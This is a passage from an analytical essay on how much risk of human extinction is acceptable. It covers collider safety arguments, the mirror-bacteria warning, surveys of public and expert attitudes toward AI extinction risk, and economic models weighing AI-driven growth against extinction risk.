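Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever", but gave no probability. In a talk at Oxford, Mangano put it below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Multiplying that by the world's population gives an expected number of deaths that is negligible even by Kent's strictest standard. It is unclear, however, whether any argument about new physics deserves that much confidence.

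### When the argument itself may be wrong

In ordinary research, a physicist can ignore an idea that has a 1% chance of being right. Kent had warned in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that when the whole world is at stake even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high". Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this warning into a formula:

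P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

A safety report gives only the first of these four quantities. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in its argument is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The first product is almost exactly one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

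Ord and colleagues think that 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, an optimistic estimate of the chance that a careful scientific argument is wrong. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that the top ones do. Hospital staff, who know that a mistake can kill, get between 1% and 2% of drug doses wrong. The CERN argument about strangelets took around 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. Nuclear physicists have also made mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

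Part of the RHIC case was flawed because it relied on the Earth and everything around it having survived so far, and overlooked the selection effect from the example of the thousand planets. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, and repaired the argument by using the Earth's age. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected bound on the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year. The flaw was worse for a collapse of the vacuum of space, which nobody could survive to see, than for exploding stars in a distant galaxy, which people could survive to count.

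If a report gives a middling estimate of a risk, an error in its argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can be only slightly too high, while it could be far too low, so doubt about the argument should raise the estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that their formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. Even so, someone who is 90% sure that the paper is wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

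The weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because nobody knows how to estimate it. The table keeps the report's one in a billion fixed and varies the rest, with a population of 6.5 billion:

| Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not needed | 1 in 1 billion | 6.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 13 |
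| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91 million | 72 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 6,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 65,000 |

Ord and colleagues imagined a society that would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without further argument, and wanted more analysis from people outside physics before the LHC ran.

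A defender of the LHC can answer that a mistake in a safety argument does not make the danger real. Stable, neutral, fast-growing black holes could exist only if several unlikely things were true at once, and that was improbable before anybody wrote a safety report. This seems a good reason to put the risk well below 0.15%. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million, the flaw adds less than one expected death. But the one-in-a-million figure would be a judgement about how strange the universe may be, not something Giddings and Mangano calculated, and such a judgement certainly cannot support a figure of 10⁻⁴⁰.

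No single report can establish a risk as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per year if reports are wrong even one time in a million, which is a difficulty for Kent. The practical remedy is to use several independent arguments, and the LHC safety case is better than the RHIC one because it does this. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million. Kent notes that theory and cosmic-ray evidence are not fully independent, because interpreting the cosmic-ray evidence requires theory.

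Ord and colleagues also argue that their reasoning would not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. There is no known way for a falling pencil to end the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it. With a collider, there is at least a proposed way this could happen, and switching the machine off avoids it.

### The warning against mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of biologists and other scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe, but they did not calculate its probability. Most molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Proteins contain left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but the group's article and its 299-page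 technical report warned that a sturdy one might spread if it escaped. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not recognise it, and neither might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

They weighed real benefits, since mirror molecules resist the enzymes that break down ordinary drugs and provoke little immune reaction, so medicines made from them could work in the body for much longer. But chemists can make such molecules without making an organism, and *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, explains that safeguards can be put in place without restricting that research. If chemistry supplies nearly all the benefit, the future with mirror bacteria is hardly better than the future without them. The cutoff for acceptable risk is then close to zero, and it matters much less whether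 the danger is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

According to Kommersant's *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* (2026), the biologists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria until there is proof that they are safe. The Brookhaven committee had instead asked whether there was any reason to delay. The biologists' position was easier to take because they thought the technology was at least a decade away, and they had no finished machine that needed permission to start. But several of them had to give up their own long-term goal of creating a mirror organism, which they did after examining the evidence.

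The danger is still uncertain, partly because a mirror bacterium would find less food it could digest. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Russian-language site kz24.news, reports that British scientific advisers thought a reversed structure might hide a bacterium from the immune system but also make it less able to infect cells. According to the same article, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers said in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic, and in July of that year the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. Specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss it.

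Binding rules have been slower to come. In October 2026 The Straits Times was still calling for them, along with checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. That month three researchers proposed detecting mirror cells by the twist in the light from fluorescent dyes attached to the cells. According to News Maven's *Would you know how to distinguish a "mirror" cell from a normal*, the researchers have not shown that the method works on mirror organisms, because there are none to test.

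Because no mirror bacteria exist, it is also hard to say what would prove them safe. Researchers can study mirror proteins and expose immune cells to them, but any argument from these parts to a whole bacterium might be flawed, and the only complete test would be to build one.

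## How much extinction risk do people say they would accept?

The physicists who judged the risk from particle colliders did so for billions of people whom nobody had consulted. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how much danger the public will accept in return for a technology's benefits, but hardly any have asked about extinction. Recent polls on AI do, but they usually ask how likely people think extinction is rather than how much risk of it they would accept.

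### Benefit, choice and dread

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use accident records, rather than surveys, to estimate how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. He assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance of the two by trial and error. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars per person per year. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk in activities they chose, such as skiing, than in ones they did not choose, such as relying on electric power. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

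Starr suggested that people judge the risks they choose against the death rate from disease, about 1% a year. A thousandth of that, about 1 in 100,000 a year, gives a rough ceiling for imposed risks. But this is one person's risk of dying in an accident that leaves everyone else alive. Accident records also show only which dangers people tolerate, and people may tolerate a danger because they have never heard of it.

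For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues directly asked 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery and nuclear power. The participants judged the risks or the benefits, then said whether each risk was acceptable as it stood or how many times safer the activity would have to be. They wanted most of the 30 to be safer, which counts against Starr's assumption that existing risks are acceptable. They tolerated more risk when they saw more benefit, and when people chose the risk, understood it or could control it.

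Slovic's review *Perception of Risk* (1987) uses "dread" for a set of hazard features that tend to occur together, including lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. A group of experts, whose rankings followed yearly deaths more closely, ranked it 20th.

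A technology that could kill everyone would arouse about as much dread as anything could, and almost nobody would have chosen to be exposed to it. These studies therefore suggest that people would accept little risk from it. We can't derive a number from them, because participants gave their answers as multiples of a current risk they already lived with, and human extinction has no past record to use as a baseline.

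### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

How much risk someone should accept depends on how bad they think extinction would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. They then adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Choosing the latter means judging extinction uniquely bad, as Parfit did.

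Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that survivors could go on to have a long future. The fourth described a future without war, crime or depression that was better than today "in every conceivable way", and which humanity would reach even if it lost 80% of its people. The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

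| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples were 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people recruited through effective altruism channels. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims and overlook what would have come afterwards. The second outcome has nearly as many victims as the third. The reminder supports this conclusion, because it roughly doubled the share without adding new facts. The effect of the very good future is harder to interpret, because that version also told participants that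 extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever, and the basic one did not.

In the experiment, the wonderful future arrives unless extinction prevents it, so it is part of the baseline that people risk losing, and a better baseline lowers the risk cutoff. People who want to build superintelligence usually promise a future that comes only if humanity takes the risk, and making that future better raises the cutoff. Nobody in the experiment had to choose between safety and utopia, so the result does not show that promising people a wonderful future makes them less willing to risk extinction.

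### Sixth out of eight

In March 2024, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*) asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by their importance for society. Reducing the risk of extinction in the next 100 years came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But when the researchers asked 185 other Americans about extinction risk alone in 2022, 63% agreed that reducing it should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

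Those 185 people put the chance of extinction within 100 years at a median of 5%. They said the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to deserve top priority. In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the medians were 15% and 40%.

The 30% is the level of risk at which Americans thought preventing extinction should come before everything else, which is different from the level they would accept. Someone may think schools are more urgent than a 10% risk of extinction and still refuse to let a company add another 1% to it. The American group also thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk, compared with the 2% they believed it spends. That answer is closer to a measure of how much they think safety is worth, though the question did not say how much the spending would reduce the risk.

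The thresholds also depended on what people had considered beforehand. In a third survey, of 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Their median threshold for extinction was then 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. But they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the others did. In a fourth survey, of 568 Americans, some participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. The training barely changed their threshold, which was 20% rather than 22%, but it lowered their estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

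Even 9.5% is far too high for anyone who weighs deaths in proportion, because humanity is about 8,000 times larger than the city. Someone who would give a disaster in the city top priority only if it were certain to happen should still set the threshold for humanity at no more than about 0.01%. Coleman and colleagues suspect that people's priorities are fairly fixed and do not come from such calculations. Alternatively, people may doubt that governments would know how to reduce the risk, but the researchers did not test this closely.

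American voters show the same pattern on AI. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from early summer 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

### Polls that come close to asking

In September 2026, while Anthropic employees' warnings about extinction were in the news, the firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. More respondents preferred pausing AI development (48%) than continuing it (31%).

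Respondents to the same poll also chose between AI safety and American leadership. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports that 43% would accept America falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep America in the lead. So a large minority will accept some danger for some benefit. But the benefit is national advantage, not longer lives or greater wealth, and the poll didn't specify the size of the risk. Someone who chose leadership may have been thinking of a 20% risk or of one in a million.

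Other polls found broadly similar views. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These answers are compatible with almost any limit on acceptable risk. Someone who would accept a 5% risk but fears the current risk is 10% would want to slow down, and so would someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk but fears it is one in a thousand.

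No large representative survey seems to have asked people directly what probability of extinction they would accept in return for a stated benefit. The few direct questions come from informal polls. *Should we build ASI*, a web page, offers a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of extinction. Its utopia includes cures for all diseases, lives as long as people want, and more wealth for everyone than the richest person has today. It also stipulates that the superintelligence would be built only if a majority approved it in a global vote, so a voter might agree because the procedure is fair rather than because the odds are good. And a single gamble can show only whether the highest risk someone would accept is above or below 10%. To locate that cutoff, a survey would have to offer different people different odds for the same benefits.

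A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, asked for the lowest probability of doom that would make developing artificial general intelligence unacceptable. Its respondents were a small, self-selected group. In a vote on what counts as "doom", about 80% of 21 people said that humans merely losing power to AI would not. One participant in the polls favoured a pause but would accept a relatively high probability of doom, because they suspected that a more intelligent species would eventually take control anyway.

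Better evidence may come from *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute project that will study what the public thinks about catastrophic risks and extinction, including how much action people want when other problems compete for the money. The project leaves open the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even welcome it. In Coleman and colleagues' samples, about 7% of Americans said extinction would be good, and roughly a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad.

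### What experts say

Experts have often estimated the risk of extinction but have almost never said how much they would accept. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, in the largest survey of its kind at the time. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer to one version was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an adapted version of the question at an event at Harvard, and attendees' median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. People who attend a talk on extinction are an unusual group, and they answered more than two years after the AI researchers did.

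Some researchers object to the question itself. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part in the survey because it invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers suggest existential threat is not their main concern. Both results can be true, because a person may put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a figure and still mention misinformation first when asked an open question.

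The public and specialists in extinction risk seem to disagree less about how likely extinction is than about how much it matters. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate of the risk this century was 6%, compared with 5% in their own American sample. They add that many experts would make prevention the top priority at far lower probabilities than the public would. The table above shows a similar gap, with 86% of people devoted to reducing existential risk finding extinction uniquely bad under the basic wording. That comparison is a little circular, since people who don't find extinction uniquely bad are less likely to devote themselves to preventing it.

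### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on safety, imagined an AI that could prove the great unproved theorems, explain what came before the Big Bang and shed light on consciousness. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

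If the catastrophe is extinction, a 2% risk means about 160 million expected deaths. On the simplest formula for the cutoff, which values extinction at zero, someone should accept this risk if they think the answers would make the future about 2% better. That is a modest value for the answer to everything, so 2% looks cautious by this formula, though it looks reckless when measured in expected deaths. The figure also covers only the value of knowledge, so someone who expected the same machine to cure cancer should accept a higher risk.

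A commenter replied that the danger from AI could not reasonably be put below 30%, and that Aaronson's position was therefore inconsistent. Whether or not 30% is right, the commenter was right to compare an estimated risk with an accepted one. Other readers mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, asked him why he believed the probability was "merely" 2%.

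The following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had never said so, then tried to answer the question. He thought the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century was far above 2%, and he expected AI to be involved somehow, because it would be involved in everything. He gave about a 2% chance to the narrower claim that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. This estimate happened to match his Faust parameter, which probably made the two easier to confuse.

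He favoured going ahead, "with extreme caution", and that decision did not depend on the match. He thought the AI race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it. Someone who believes that expects the technology to remove some of the existing risk of extinction, so they are no longer accepting a risk of extinction in exchange for knowledge.

### Small numbers, wording and pretend stakes

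People judge very small probabilities badly, which would be a problem even for a good survey of accepted risk. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman described a chemical plant to different groups of people and varied the yearly chance of a fatal accident. People who read 1 in 100,000 found the plant about as risky as those who read 1 in 10 million, unless they also had detailed comparisons with more familiar dangers. If these were the chances of human extinction, the first would mean 80,000 expected deaths and the second 800.

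Some questionnaires cannot record such differences. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction in the next decade or two, using a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of 1%. A respondent who put the chance at Compton's figure of three in a million would have had to answer either 0% or 1%, which is about 3,000 times too high. If a survey of accepted risk used the same slider, everyone with a cutoff below 0.5% would appear to accept no risk.

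Wording can reverse people's choices even when the numbers are simple. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain one. When the same certain programme was described as leaving 400 to die, only 22% chose it. A gamble with human survival can also be worded either way, since "a 90% chance of utopia" and "a 10% chance that every child alive is killed" can describe the same machine.

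Survey answers also have no consequences for the people who give them. Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), had people choose between safer and riskier lotteries, then multiplied the prizes by as much as 90. People became much more cautious when the larger prizes were real, but hardly changed their choices when the money was imaginary. If the same is true of extinction, people would accept less risk in a real decision than they do on a questionnaire, but no experiment can test this.

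## How much extinction risk do economic models accept in return for growth?

Researchers have rarely asked people what risk of extinction they would accept, but economists can try to infer it from what people pay for small gains in safety and from estimates of how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones combines the two to ask how much extinction risk a society should take for faster growth. The figures here come from his 2023 working paper, which he published in a journal in 2024.

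### A machine with an off switch

Imagine an AI that society can run for T years and then switch off for good. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and humanity faces a yearly hazard h of extinction. If consumption starts at c₀, it ends at

c = c₀ × e^(gT),

and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−hT). To keep the model simple, Jones supposes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, as soon as people choose T. Survivors then consume c every year for ever. Let u(c) be the utility of a year of life at that level of consumption, with death at zero. The expected value of choosing T is then proportional to

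e^(−hT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the machine for one more year costs a chance h of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. The best time to stop is when the loss equals the gain, so that h × u(c) = g × c × u′(c). Rearranging gives Jones's rule, which is to stop when

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/h.

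Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for the average American today. The discount rate and population size cancel out because they scale the loss and the gain equally.

Suppose a machine brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. The first year's risk is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption (1% of 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so people should switch the machine on. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop when it is worth 10, because the loss then equals the gain. If the risk is 2% a year, the first year's loss is 12%, which exceeds the 10% gain, so they should never start.

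How long v takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility in consumption, which is how fast extra consumption loses value. At a curvature of 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. At higher curvatures, each doubling adds less than the one before. With today's American consumption set at 1, and v at 6 in each case, the formulas are:

- curvature 1: u = 6 + ln c, so v = 6 + ln c
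- curvature 2: u = 7 − 1/c, so v = 7c − 1
- curvature 3: u = 6.5 − 1/(2c²), so v = 6.5c² − 0.5

With logarithmic utility, v reaches 10 only when ln c is 4, which means that consumption has grown about 55-fold. At a curvature of 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%. The results for a 1% yearly risk are:

| Curvature | Years of use | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
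|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

A 55-fold gain is roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries. Jones finds it remarkable that, under logarithmic utility, a one-in-three chance of ending human existence is worth taking for that gain. He calls the yearly risks "completely made up", and the answer depends heavily on them. For example, with logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1.5%, the machine should run for about 7 years, at a total risk of about 10%.

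Logarithmic utility also leads the planner, oddly, to accept more total risk when the machine is safer. If the yearly risk is only 0.5%, the planner runs the machine for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50%. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the accepted total rises towards 63%, because another doubling of consumption is always worth some risk of extinction. At a curvature of 2, the planner accepts only a very small total risk from a very safe machine.

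The value of 6 is also an American figure. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. Under the logarithmic formula, someone who consumes a fifth of the American average values a year of life at about 4.4 years of their own consumption. They would switch the machine on at a 2% yearly risk, which the average American would refuse. Most people are poorer than the average American, so the acceptable risk would probably be higher in a calculation for the whole world.

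### Why infinite wealth may add so little

If curvature is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume. The table shows how quickly people approach that limit under Jones's formulas.

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility at curvature 1 | Utility at curvature 2 | Utility at curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
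| 55 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.0 | 6.5 |

At a curvature of 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum utility from consumption. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level for ever, infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Logarithmic utility has no maximum, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this implication "unappealing", and sees that judgement as consistent with the large economic literature that assumes a curvature above 1.

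Some evidence also supports a higher curvature. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites studies of behaviour that mostly put it above 1, and uses 1.5. But these studies observe people making ordinary choices about work, saving and risk. Nobody has had to choose whether to become 55 times richer, so the right-hand end of the curve is an extrapolation.

The ceiling may also move. In his extension of *‘The AI Dilemma’* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that what wealth can do for someone depends on what there is to buy. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics. If AI led to new products that raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, infinite wealth would justify a risk of 25% rather than 14%. So the claim that extra wealth adds little is much more likely to hold if the wealth buys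 more of the same goods than if it buys goods nobody has invented yet.

### Growth without AI, and the option to pause

Jones assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI, whereas Houlden assumes that it grows by 2% a year. If utility is close to logarithmic and AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, this change cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15, and the total extinction risk from about 31% to 14%. The period is shorter because AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that was going to become richer anyway. If the curvature of utility is 2, the same change makes it best never to start using AI at any discount rate below 7%. The change matters much less if AI brings 30% growth.

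Houlden also considers a pause that makes AI safer. In his example, AI brings 30% growth with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause reduces that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In the most favourable case, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3%. It helps only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk by a tenth. In his other cases, the pause does slight harm because the delayed growth is worth more than the extra safety.

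Longer pauses can be better. If each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by about 10%, the best pause is 5 years in one of Houlden's cases and 13 years in another with a lower discount rate. In August 2025 he reported an error in these calculations. His code had compared each pause only with others of similar length, so it could miss a much longer one that was better. Correcting the error produced more cases in which some pause is best. These results assume that people use the time to make AI safer, and Houlden doubts that pausing alone would make it safer.

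### A single gamble

Jones's other model does not need a guess about the risk, because it solves for the risk cutoff, 1 − U₀/U₁. Society adopts AI permanently or not at all. If it adopts AI, there is a one-off chance that everyone dies at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which means a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200. Jones adds up everyone's utility over time, with a discount rate that exceeds the birth rate by 1 percentage point. The cutoffs are:

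| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, infinite consumption raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%. The 7.1% is half of the 14% calculated earlier, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would have brought half of the discounted gain anyway.

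Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk much more than extra consumption does. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". To an individual, a 1% chance of dying from disease and a 1% chance of dying in an extinction add up to a 2% chance of dying, and the split between them doesn't matter. A fall in one can therefore directly offset a rise in the other, while extra consumption adds less and less to well-being as people approach the ceiling.

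The size of the effect is easy to check. If the quality of life stays constant, the value of the future is proportional to one divided by the sum of Jones's 1% net discount rate and the death rate. That is 1/0.02, or 50, without AI, and 1/0.015, or about 67, with half the mortality. The cutoff is then 1 − 50/67, or 25%, before anyone becomes a cent richer. (Bostrom's models, which measure the benefits mainly in years of life, rely on the same exchange.)

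So a cutoff near 30% comes mostly from the medical benefits of AI. It assumes that AI halves everyone's death rate from the start and that nobody could achieve this more safely. If slower research without the dangerous AI would also halve mortality, the baseline should include those longer lives, and most of the extra tolerance for risk disappears.

### The surprise at low discount rates

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less extinction risk if AI brings only wealth. When Jones lowers the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, so that births outpace discounting, the highest extinction risk the planner accepts in return for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, at a curvature of 2. This cutoff would fall to zero if the planner did not discount the future at all, even for deaths, because an endless future would be at stake and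 infinite wealth would improve each year of it by only a limited amount.

But if AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. The net discount rate plus the death rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. Dividing one by each sum gives about 182 and 2,000, so the future with AI is worth eleven times as much.

The reason is the shrinking population. If the planner gives later years as much weight as earlier ones, these rates describe a population that shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI and by only 0.05% a year with it. AI then multiplies the total number of years that people will ever live by eleven, so it is unsurprising that a view that counts all those years would justify a large gamble. Jones also offers a version in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and the cutoff without discounting is 50%. That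 is still enormous, but it does not depend on a population trend that continues forever.

More births would enlarge the population, as longer lives do, so the blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. This raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk from 30% in Jones's version to 52%. With still faster population growth, the formula gives meaningless cutoffs above 100%. If each additional person counts for less than the one before, as additional consumption does in Jones's model, the cutoff falls to 36% with a logarithmic formula and to 8% with a more curved one.

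The 36% figure is unreliable because harsimony sets today's population at 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the formula treats a world that keeps its present population as no better than extinction. In the version that gives 8%, the population is already so large that extra people add almost no value. The spread in estimates still shows how much Jones's result for low discount rates depends on assuming that a world with twice as many people is twice as good.

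Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary reason to distinguish them, which is that the survivors can have more children if only some people die. If we value extinction as far below zero as the successful future is above it, every cutoff in Jones's table halves, so 4.9% becomes about 2.5% and 29% becomes 14.5%.

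### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so much less

Growiec and Prettner use a similar method and reach a far lower cutoff. They consider an AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over the important decisions. If its goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies immediately. If not, the economy grows by 30% a year, compared with 1.75% without a takeover. With a discount rate of 3% and a curvature of 1.5, their planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage gives this as 0.0028%, but their table and their discussion both support 0.28%.)

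Their results vary even more with curvature than Jones's do. The last column gives the value of a year of life today that their published cutoffs imply.

| Curvature | Highest accepted risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 3 |
| 1 | 45% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 |

Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, whatever the curvature of the utility function, because people's choices about safety suggest that figure. Growiec and Prettner instead fix the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which puts it at roughly one dollar a year for an American who consumes 40,000 dollars a year. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 17 million dollars to that American, whereas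 Jones uses 250,000 dollars.

This assumption explains most of the difference from Jones. If the threshold were a dollar a day instead of a dollar a year, Growiec and Prettner's cutoff would rise from 0.28% to about 5%. If they used Jones's value of life and kept all their other assumptions, it would be about 16%. They describe their conclusion as robust to a wide variety of parameters, but they do not vary this one. Someone may have good reasons to set a limit of 0.28%, but the usual evidence on what people pay for safety does not imply that limit.

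The calculation also leaves out longer lives, which were the largest benefit in Jones's model. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI might reduce other dangers, which would favour the gamble, but they argue that it might increase them instead and that the risk from AI itself is probably far larger.

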